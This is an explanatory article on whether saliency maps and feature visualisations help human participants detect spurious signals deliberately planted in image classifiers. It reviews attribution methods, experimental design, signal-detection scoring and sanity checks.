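# Do Saliency Maps and Feature Visualisations Help People Find Planted Signals?

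## What saliency maps and feature visualisations are meant to show

Saliency maps and feature visualisations are pictures that researchers compute from a neural network to find out what the network responds to. A saliency map, or attribution map, is a heatmap over one image. Its bright parts mark the pixels that most influence the network's output for that image. A feature visualisation is an artificial image that a program adjusts step by step until it activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented a version of each, and many variants have followed.

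Engineers use these pictures largely to catch networks that give right answers for the wrong reasons. A classifier that seems to recognise a disease on X-rays, for instance, may have learned to recognise which hospital took them. To test whether the pictures help people catch such faults, researchers plant a known signal and compare how often people find it with and without the pictures.

### Image classifiers

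An image enters a neural network classifier as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour image. The network passes these numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, apply the same small detector at every position, so the output of one detector (a feature map, or channel) keeps the rough layout of the image.

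Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on a large collection of images. No engineer chooses which features the model uses, so if a tag in the corner predicts the label as well as the state of the lungs does, training can produce a model that relies on the tag.

### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient map. Take an image I and the score S that the network gives to one class. For the pixel in row i and column j, compute the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel's brightness and drop the sign:

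M(i, j) = |∂S / ∂I(i, j)|

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three channel values. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. The map therefore shows which pixels would change the score most if they were altered very slightly. This is different from showing which pixels produced the score, and much of the later work tries to get from the first to the second.

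Raw gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that no human could tell apart, and they proposed to average the fluctuations away. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise ε to each, and takes the mean of the resulting maps:

M̂(I) = (1/n) × [M(I + ε₁) + … + M(I + εₙ)]

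In their trials, the map hardly changed beyond 50 copies and looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's brightness range. They also found that display choices matter a good deal. A few pixels tend to have very large gradients, and unless the programmer caps them (at the 99th percentile, say), the map may be almost entirely black. Two experimenters can therefore compute the same numbers but show their participants quite different pictures.

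Gradients have a further fault, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network of one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from one to the other:

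IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the network's output, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

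The choice of baseline affects which pixels can receive attribution. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline, so a black pixel never receives attribution against a black baseline. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect for maps that multiply gradients by pixel values, where the map of a black ball on a white background will not highlight the ball. A black mark planted in an image would not appear in such a map even if the model relied on nothing else. The choice of baseline remains unsettled, and *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) is devoted to it. The straight-line path is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates that other paths between the two images satisfy nearly all of the same axioms.

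Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces coarser maps. It starts from the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps respond to things like object parts. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. For VGG, a common network design, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which the program stretches over the photograph. Though coarse, the maps are more specific to the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM gave different maps for the two classes, while guided backpropagation, a sharper-looking variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same picture for both.

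LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a classifier's output without using gradients. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of the patches, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to these records, counting the variants closest to the original more heavily, and displays the patches with the largest positive weights. The method works on any classifier, but it can only express an effect as the presence or absence of a patch. The paper gives the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", where no patch is responsible for the label because the tone covers the whole image. Other heatmaps have the same problem with a cue that has no location.

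### Feature visualisation

A feature visualisation concerns the network in general and no image in particular. The program searches for the image that maximises the activation a of a chosen unit, minus a penalty:

Î = arg max [ a(I) − λ‖I‖² ]

The term ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how much it counts. Simonyan and colleagues used this objective with a class score in place of the activation a. The search works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The program starts from a blank image or random noise, computes how each pixel affects the activation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The target can be a single unit at one position, a class score or a whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article in the online journal *Distill*, uses channels for most of its pictures.

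The penalty is a form of regularisation, which is any method of steering the search towards images a person can interpret. Without regularisation, the search usually ends in fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks meaningless to people. Some researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step. Others shift, rotate or rescale it slightly before every update, so that only patterns that survive these changes can develop. The strongest approach uses a second model, trained on real photographs, to restrict the search to images that resemble them. This gives the most lifelike results, but it also makes the second model's contribution hard to separate from that of the network under study. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) take up this concern in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature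 Visualization*, asking whether such attractive pictures accurately show what a network is selective for.

An alternative to synthesising images is to search a dataset for exemplars, the real photographs that activate the unit most. Synthesis is meant to separate what activates the unit from what merely appears alongside it. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, for example, the unit may respond to either the dogs or the grass. But synthesis normally produces one extreme image and leaves out whatever activates the unit moderately, so exemplars can show more variety. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose first synthesised image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of synthesised images suggested fur texture instead, as did the exemplars, which included a spoon with a similar colour and grain.

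### A signal in the model and a signal in the image

Suppose an engineer and a radiologist look at the same heatmap over a chest X-ray. The engineer wants to know whether the classifier relies on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film, and the answer doesn't depend on whether this patient is healthy. The radiologist wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia, which doesn't depend on the network.

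A saliency map that highlights the token answers the engineer's question but does not help the radiologist. A map that highlights a patch of diseased lung may be just what the radiologist needs, but it gives the engineer little assurance about other films. The radiologist does not need the map to describe the network correctly, since a box drawn around the lesion by any other program would be just as useful. Feature visualisations are relevant only to the engineer's kind of question, because they do not show a particular patient's film.

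The token example comes from a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied X-rays from several hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of films at Mount Sinai but 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health. They trained a network to identify the source of a film, and it was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time for these two. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) A pneumonia classifier trained on both sources could therefore improve its predictions a great deal by recognising the hospital, and its AUC fell from 0.931 on new films from the same two sources to 0.815 on films from Indiana.

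Heatmaps of the network that identified hospitals highlighted the token. But on average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough for the network to identify the National Institutes of Health with at least 95 per cent confidence. The token was a conspicuous part of a signal that ran through most of the image, so covering it would have removed very little of that signal. The snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf and husky study is also a signal in the model, though it is easier to see.

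### What counts as informative

A display is informative if people who see it answer the question better than people in a suitable comparison group. That group may see no display, a placebo such as a random heatmap, or an easily produced alternative such as exemplars. Better answers than with no display show that the display has some use, but there is reason to prefer it to the alternative only if it helps people more than the alternative does.

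Any claim that heatmaps help people judge models better has to cover both flawed and sound models. A heatmap that made people suspicious of every model would lead them to reject more flawed models, but also more sound ones, without making them any better at telling the two apart.

A display only appears informative if people feel that it helped them but answer no better than the comparison group. Confidence and satisfaction are worth recording separately from accuracy, and Borowski and colleagues collected both confidence ratings and participants' impressions of the pictures. Much of the early case for these displays rested on impressions alone. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for their maps, so they judged them partly by visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not the background. This standard works against finding planted signals, because if a model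 relies on the background, an accurate map will look incoherent.

### Why researchers plant signals, and what has to follow

With a model from ordinary practice, nobody can check whether a participant has correctly identified what it relies on. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports classifiers that lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The drop is good evidence that the classifiers relied on something specific to the source of their training X-rays, but it does not identify what. If a participant looks at a heatmap and blames a text marker, the drop cannot confirm that they are right. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would tell whether an odd-looking map was the fault of the model or of the attribution method. Five years later, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reported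 that there was still no generally agreed way to evaluate explanations.

Planting a signal gives researchers a known answer against which to check participants' responses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the pre-pubescent children in a training set and trained a network to estimate age group. They then confirmed that adding the tag to other X-rays pushed the prediction towards that group, so a participant who says the model relies on the tag is right. They chose signals that occupy a definite region so that the expected map would be unambiguous, but the hospital signal in the chest X-rays was much less clearly confined to one area. A planted tag is therefore a fairly easy case, which makes failure to find it hard to excuse.

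For a display to help someone find a planted signal, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The signal takes hold: the model really relies on it or, in the radiologist's kind of task, the image really contains it.
2. The display contains the signal.
3. The viewer notices it and understands what it is.
4. The viewer's decision improves.

Each link can fail even when the earlier ones hold. A network may not learn the tag that its makers wanted it to learn. A map may omit a signal that the model relies on, as with the black mark and the black baseline, or it may hardly depend on what the model has learned. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested for this second problem. A viewer may see a bright corner on the map and not realise that it matters.

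The last step is to go from noticing something unexpected in a saliency map to deciding whether to reject the model, and people can fail at it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo. They confirmed that it classified images by the background and found that the maps highlighted the background. Most participants reported that the highlights were not where they had expected them, but they did not clearly reject the model.

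People can also reach the right verdict without help from the map. In the same study, participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. To tell whether the map helped, a study needs a comparison group that doesn't see it.

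## How a planted-signal test is built and scored

A planted-signal test needs two matched models, one that relies on the planted cue and one that does not. The experimenter must establish which model relies on the cue before any participant sees a map.

### Planting the signal and checking that it took hold

The experimenter alters the training images of only one class. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) did this with three signals: the hospital tag (the letters "MGH"), vertical stripes and a blurred background. They then trained each network in the usual way.

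To find out whether a network had come to rely on the signal, they defined a spurious score:

SC = P[ f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts for an image x without the signal, x + s is the same image with the signal added, and j is the linked class. Suppose a model puts 1,000 untagged X-rays into age groups other than pre-puberty. The experimenter pastes the tag onto each one and runs the model again. If the model now classifies 900 as pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Images the model already assigned to the linked class don't count, since the tag could not move them there.

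A model counts as flawed if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals, as normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals and every class, and as neither otherwise. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind from different random seeds, so that their measurements would not depend on a single network.

A network that gets tagged X-rays right may be using the tag or the bones, and its accuracy alone does not show which. Pasting the tag onto an older child's X-ray puts the two in conflict, and the prediction shows which one the network follows. For their earlier network, trained on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo, Adebayo and colleagues instead tested it on backgrounds with no animals, and it was right 97 per cent of the time. This shows that the network can classify from the background alone, but not that it would follow the background over a clearly visible dog.

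A model can also rely on an attribute only slightly, which makes the answer key harder to write. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used generated pictures of two invented animals, both made of blocks, that differ in the position of their legs. The generator can change one attribute and hold the rest fixed, so the researchers could count how often each change flipped the model's prediction. Moving the legs flipped it in 41.7 per cent of cases, changing the animal's colour in 7.1 per cent and changing the shape of the blocks in 3.9 per cent. Changing the background colour flipped it in 2.6 per cent, even though background colour had no connection with the class in training.

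By that measure, block shape and background look almost equally important, but their effects differ in direction. Sixt and colleagues fitted a straight line relating changes in each attribute to the resulting changes in the model's score. The line accounted for 31 per cent of the variation for block shape and less than 1 per cent for background. Rounder blocks pushed the score consistently one way, while changes to the background shifted it at random. Adebayo and colleagues avoid such borderline cases by setting thresholds that keep only models with a very strong dependence or almost none. Their test therefore doesn't cover mildly biased models, which an engineer may also have to judge.

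### The normal model and the choice of signal

The normal model exposes people who call every model flawed, and it also controls for how conspicuous the planted signal is. People may suspect a hospital tag because it stands out, whether or not the model uses it. If participants see the flawed and the normal model on the same tagged images, they can't identify the flawed one from the tag's presence alone.

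A "normal" model is one that passes the experimenters' tests for three signals, but it may still rely on some cue that nobody thought of. A participant who spots that cue and rejects the model has done well, yet the rejection counts as a false alarm. Asking participants for their reasons is the main protection against this.

The choice of images determines whether participants can succeed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a user of saliency maps can find the tag in one of two ways. They may look at the map for a tagged image, computed for the linked class, and notice that the tag dominates it. Or they may look at maps for untagged images and notice that something is wrong, which requires much more from both the user and the map. An experimenter who shows only tagged images of the linked class has already done part of the search. An engineer with thousands of images and no suspicion about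 tags might never look at a tagged one.

Adebayo and colleagues describe the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as non-visible. People can see the blur, and it occupies a definite region, so an accurate map should highlight the background, but nothing there looks foreign. A viewer who sees the background highlighted may conclude that the model has learned about grass or furniture, when the cue is actually the picture's sharpness. With a tag, knowing where to look is nearly the same as knowing what the cue is. Using both kinds of signal lets an experiment separate locating a cue from identifying it. A test built only on tags would overstate how well a heatmap conveys what a cue is.

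Sixt and colleagues had this difficulty in mind when they gave their animals both a colour and a shape, which occupy the same pixels, so a highlight cannot distinguish them. They also objected to dogs pasted onto bamboo forests, because such pictures look artificial and lead people to suspect the background straight away. If people can find the cue without help, a display cannot improve on that. They therefore first tested a simple alternative to explanations, a grid of pictures sorted by the model's score. Of the 43 people whose answers they kept, 86 per cent identified the legs as relevant but only 49 per cent identified the colour, so a better display could still help with colour.

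### What participants know beforehand

Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one of them about the possible signals. The informed participants resemble an auditor checking a model against a list of known faults. The uninformed participants resemble an engineer who receives a finished model and has no idea what might be wrong with it. Success in the informed group shows that a display can help people confirm a fault they already suspect, but it is little evidence that the display would have led them to suspect it.

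Studies can tell participants more or less about the planted signal. The instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explain that models pick up spurious correlations, and give the example of a wolf classifier that learned to rely on snow. For one of the two models, they also explain that the researchers added some potentially spurious concepts to its list. Participants therefore know what kind of fault to expect and have good reason to think there is one to find, but they don't know which concepts are at fault.

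A question can also reveal the planted signal. Sixt and colleagues asked how relevant each of five named attributes was to the system. This fairly tests whether people can judge a list of candidates, but no participant had to think of colour unprompted. A study of people who haven't been told about the signal has to ask its open questions first and any question that names the signal last.

Participants' prior knowledge of the subject also matters. Adebayo and colleagues used dog breeds for their human studies, and they suspected that participants in the 2020 study had relied on wrong labels because most people can judge a label like "beagle" for themselves. Invented animals avoid this problem, as do the artificial curves used in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where participants had to predict a simulated classifier's output. The drawback is that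 real engineers and radiologists know their material and may use a map differently because of it. Experience with machine learning is another variable. The 200 people in the 2022 study included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field.

### The same people or different people

In a within-subjects design, each participant works both with and without the display. Comparing each person with themselves removes the large differences between people in skill and caution, so the study needs fewer participants. But people carry what they learn in one condition into the next. Someone who discovers the hospital tag using a map will look for it later without one. Varying the order between participants spreads this effect across both conditions but does not remove it. Whatever the order, participants who have been told about the planted signal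 cannot later be tested as if they had not been.

A between-subjects design gives each participant only one condition, which prevents this carry-over but requires more participants. Adebayo and colleagues mixed the two designs. Sixt and colleagues used a within-subjects design for their first study, in which the same people judged the legs and the colour. Their main study used a between-subjects design, in which 240 people each saw one of three displays. They also barred anyone who had taken part in one study from joining another.

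Random assignment keeps a between-subjects comparison fair only if the groups stay intact. After reading the written answers, Sixt and colleagues excluded people who had copied and pasted or had badly misunderstood the task. This removed 9 of the 80 people who saw the grid, but 21 of the 80 who saw highlighted "concepts", patterns that a program had extracted from the network. If a display confuses people and they are then excluded, the remaining group is more capable than the original one. That would favour the concept group, which still did far worse, so the exclusions can't explain this result, but they might explain a smaller difference between groups.

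### What participants have to answer

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of behavioural experiments on saliency maps, lists several studies of bug identification that measured different things. In both studies by Adebayo and colleagues, participants said whether they would recommend the model. In another, participants reported whether the model relied on an artefact, and a fourth study recorded how participants went about the task. The percentages and ratings from such studies are not on the same scale.

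A deployment rating is the measure closest to a real decision. In the 2020 study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. But the rating depends on both whether participants think the model has a flaw and whether they think the flaw matters. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, users called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A high rating for a flawed model may therefore mean that a participant missed the flaw, or saw it and didn't mind. A low rating is just as ambiguous, so Adebayo and colleagues also had participants choose from four prepared reasons for their rating or write their own.

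A forced choice tests detection alone. The participant answers yes or no to whether the model relies on the cue, and someone who guesses evenly would score 50 per cent on average. Uneven guessing can score higher. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, three of the five attributes were relevant, so anyone who always answered "relevant" would score 60 per cent without looking at a picture. Showing two models side by side and asking which one relies on the cue removes this problem, because participants can't say yes to both. It also makes the task easier than in practice, where an engineer rarely has a sound version of the model for comparison.

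Multiple choice lowers the guessing rate to one in k for k options. If 40 per cent of people choose correctly from four options, and everyone who doesn't know guesses evenly, then only 20 per cent knew the answer, because a quarter of the other 80 per cent guessed it. The format suits trojans, which are planted associations that make a network give a chosen output whenever a particular trigger appears, because the trigger is often a definite object that can be listed as an option. But people then only have to recognise the trigger rather than discover it, and implausible options raise the score because they are easy to eliminate. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) warns that true/false and multiple-choice answers are prone to lucky guesses and do not record a person's second choice.

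Letting participants describe the pattern in their own words avoids giving them hints, but someone has to judge the answers. Baer and colleagues had two people code 200 descriptions of the pattern that the classifier used. The coders agreed on 86.5 per cent of them and settled the rest by discussion. An answer that only described the heatmap, such as that the AI "focused on the hot areas", did not count as naming a pattern. This rule would be useful in any study of saliency maps.

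### Separating detection from suspicion

Suppose a study shows people equal numbers of flawed and normal models and asks them to say yes or no to whether each is flawed. With a map, they correctly call 80 per cent of the flawed models flawed, up from 60 per cent without one, but they also wrongly call 45 per cent of the normal models flawed, up from 20 per cent. Counting only the flawed models would therefore overstate how much the map helped.

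Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, can be used to weigh these two changes against each other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies the theory to monitoring AI systems in general, where overseers look for cues that point to risk or misbehaviour. In a planted-signal test, saying yes to a flawed model is a hit and saying yes to a normal one is a false alarm. The theory assumes that the viewer forms an impression of how suspicious each model looks. These impressions vary, but flawed models look more suspicious on average. The viewer says yes whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold.

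Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that flawed and normal models leave, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes the threshold. If the impressions follow two normal distributions with equal spread, both come directly from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell the models apart. A criterion of 0 is neutral, a positive one means people are reluctant to say yes, and a negative one means they say it readily.

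Without the map, d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.10, and c is about 0.29. With the map, d′ is 0.84 + 0.13, or about 0.97, and c is about −0.36.

| | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 80% |
| False alarms | 20% | 45% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 67.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | −0.36 |

People with the map report more flaws, but they are no better at telling flawed models from normal ones. An experimenter who tested only flawed models would have seen the 20-point rise in hits and concluded that the map helped. There would have been a real gain if hits had risen to 80 per cent while false alarms stayed at 20 per cent, which would have given a d′ of 1.68.

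The small fall in d′ also does not show that the map did harm. With 100 independent answers for each percentage, the standard error of the difference in d′ is about 0.27, twice the size of the fall. The change in the criterion, 0.65, is nearly five times its standard error of about 0.13. The data would give strong evidence that the map made people more suspicious, but no evidence that it changed their ability to discriminate. More suspicion may be welcome where missing a flaw would be very harmful, but telling people to be stricter might achieve it more easily than a heatmap.

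Researchers who doubt that the distributions are normal can use other measures. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), on explanations for recommender systems, uses A′ and a bias measure. A′ runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination, and the bias measure is negative when people lean towards reporting a signal. In the example, A′ goes from 0.79 to 0.77 and the bias from 0.45 to −0.53, so the conclusion is the same.

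Sixt and colleagues' results show a milder version of this pattern. One group saw counterfactuals, pictures altered step by step so that the model's prediction changes. This group identified the legs and the colour as relevant more often than the group that saw only the sorted grid, but it also wrongly called the background relevant more often. Averaged over the attributes, the hit rates were about 79 per cent for the grid and 91 per cent for the counterfactuals, and the false-alarm rates were about 17 and 25 per cent. These averages give a d′ of roughly 1.8 for the grid and 2.0 for the counterfactuals, and a criterion of roughly 0.07 and −0.33. Much of the apparent success with colour therefore came from participants being readier to call things relevant.

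### Scoring a marked location

Some studies have people click on the cue or draw a box around it. This gives more information than a yes-or-no answer, because a person who says "flawed" for the wrong reason will usually mark the wrong place. It also changes how often a guess is right. A 64-by-64-pixel patch covers 4,096 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, so a random click lands on it 8.2 per cent of the time.

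The scoring rules can raise that figure. If a click within 16 pixels of the patch on any side also counts, the target grows to 96 by 96 pixels and chance rises to 18.4 per cent, provided the patch is not near an edge. If people may click five times and one hit is enough, a random clicker has a 35 per cent chance of success even under the strict rule. People tend to click the middle of a picture and anything that stands out, rather than at random, so the best estimate of chance comes from people who mark the same images without a map, with the patch in varying positions.

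A participant asked to mark the cue's location may click on the brightest spot of the saliency map. The score then measures the map rather than the participant's understanding, and a placebo map with a bright spot elsewhere could lead the participant to click the wrong place. Marking a location works best when participants are also asked what the cue is. It works badly for a blur that covers the whole background, because almost any click outside the object is correct.

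Radiologists faced a similar problem long before saliency maps. For a standard receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, readers rate how confident they are that a film is abnormal, and the analyst plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off in the ratings. A reader who overlooks a tumour but calls the film abnormal because of a harmless shadow still gets credit. To prevent this, readers using the localisation ROC method (LROC) make one mark per film, which counts as a hit only if it is close enough to the lesion. In the free-response method (FROC), readers can make any number of marks, and the analyst plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per film.

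Both methods work for planted signals, as long as some of the cases contain no signal. However, the area under a localisation curve has to be interpreted differently from the area under an ordinary ROC curve. Pure guessing gives an area of 0.5 under an ordinary ROC curve but only about 0.04 under a localisation curve with the 64-pixel patch, because the guesser must also get the location right.

Marking the wrong place should be scored as a separate category, for displays as well as for people. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), an experiment on fault detection, distinguishes five kinds of AI output: correct detections, misplaced highlights, misses, correct rejections and false alarms. A misplaced highlight occurs when there is a fault but the system marks something else. Counting it as a detection would overstate the system's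 accuracy, while counting it as a miss would hide that it may send the viewer to the wrong spot.

### How many participants a test needs

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of declaring an effect when there is none. For two groups of people who each give one right-or-wrong answer, the number needed in each group is roughly:

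n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power, and p₁ and p₂ are the proportions correct. Detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent requires n = 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 people per group. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed, so detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent requires about 385 people per group.

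Collecting several answers from each person reduces the number of participants needed, since a score over many trials is steadier than a single answer. Baer and colleagues scored each person on 20 test trials and calculated that 50 people per group would give 80 per cent power to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The calculation assumed that individual scores would have a standard deviation of 0.173. In the group with fully correct explanations it was 0.237, because some people did very well while others stayed near chance, so that group's average was less precise than planned. Analysts also have to treat the person as the unit of analysis, because a thousand answers from 50 people carry less information than a thousand answers from a thousand people.

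Splitting a sample over many conditions leaves few participants in each. The 200 participants in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues covered 16 combinations of display, model and instruction, and the 54 in the 2020 study covered three kinds of map and five kinds of model. Even with some within-person comparisons, studies of this size could easily miss moderate effects. *Debiased-CAM* also notes that many user studies fail to find effects, and suggests that insensitive measures and tasks may be why.

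### When no difference appears

Suppose 50 per cent of 50 people without a map answer correctly, compared with 60 per cent of 50 people with one. The difference is not statistically significant, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29 percentage points. It would be a mistake to report that the map had no effect, because the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect or a large benefit.

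Sixt and colleagues wrote that counterfactuals "performed similarly" to the sorted grid. Average scores were 84.5 per cent with counterfactuals and 80.8 per cent with the grid, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.441). They could therefore say that they had not shown an advantage. To claim similarity, they would have needed to state how large a difference would matter and then rule it out.

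A non-inferiority test does this in one direction. The researcher sets a margin in advance and tests whether the data exclude a loss larger than that margin. Baer and colleagues set it at 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 trials, and paired this test with an ordinary test for any reduction at all. The pair allows four verdicts:

- a reduction that may exceed the margin
- a detectable reduction that is smaller than the margin
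- no reduction of meaningful size
- an inconclusive result

Two of their comparisons show why a finding of no meaningful difference needs separating from an inconclusive result, since an ordinary test finds nothing significant in either comparison. When they lowered the correctness of the highlights from 70 to 55 per cent, accuracy fell by 1.9 points and the second test ruled out a loss of 10 points, so they could report no meaningful difference. When they lowered correctness from 100 to 85 per cent, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the result was inconclusive.

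An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two displays is within a set margin in either direction. It is the right test for a claim that a saliency map makes no practical difference, whereas a non-inferiority test suits a claim that a display needing fewer resources to produce is at least nearly as good as one needing more. The researcher must fix the margin for either test before seeing the data, because any two displays would pass with a wide enough margin. Both tests can also need large samples. If half the people in each group answer correctly and each gives a single answer, showing with 80 per cent power that two displays differ by less than 10 points takes about 430 people per group.

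## Whether the map contains the planted signal at all

People cannot find a planted signal in a map that does not contain it. Researchers can test whether a map contains the signal without recruiting participants, either by comparing the maps of different networks or by comparing a map with the signal's known position.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A flawed model and a normal model can share the same architecture and differ only in their weights, so a map can help someone tell them apart only if it changes when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each stage, they compared the new maps with the originals.

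Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed a good deal when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and so did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. An engineer using either guided method would have seen the same map for a trained network as for an untrained one.

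With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues took the signs of the scores into account, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score therefore leaves out the signs, which depend most on the model.

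The outline remains because the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background appears in the map whatever the weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the map and makes the maps of different networks look alike. They also found that conclusions about images did not apply directly to text.

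Another test in the 2018 study comes closer to a planted signal because it changes what the network can learn from the data. The researchers shuffled the labels of a training set and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images because the shuffled labels are unrelated to what the images show. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. Its integrated gradients maps also changed, but they still showed the digit so clearly that an analyst could have mistaken them for maps of a sound model.

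### Why an edge detector makes a good comparison

Some of these maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. To see where the resemblance might come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In an even area, the same ones are active from one pixel to the next, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The outlines of objects therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random. The researchers suggested that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

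This matters for planted signals because a hospital tag has many sharp edges. An edge detector would highlight the tag's letters on any X-ray that had them, so a map that highlights the tag is not by itself evidence that the network relies on it. Viewers are still likely to take it as evidence, especially if they have been told that the map shows which parts of the image are important to the network's prediction.

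### Objections to the randomisation test

Later work accepted that a map should depend on the model but questioned whether the 2018 tests measure this dependence well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of tasks had confounded the results. For example, when an image contains only a digit on a black background, two networks that have learned quite different rules may both have to use the digit's strokes, and accurate maps of both networks would look alike.

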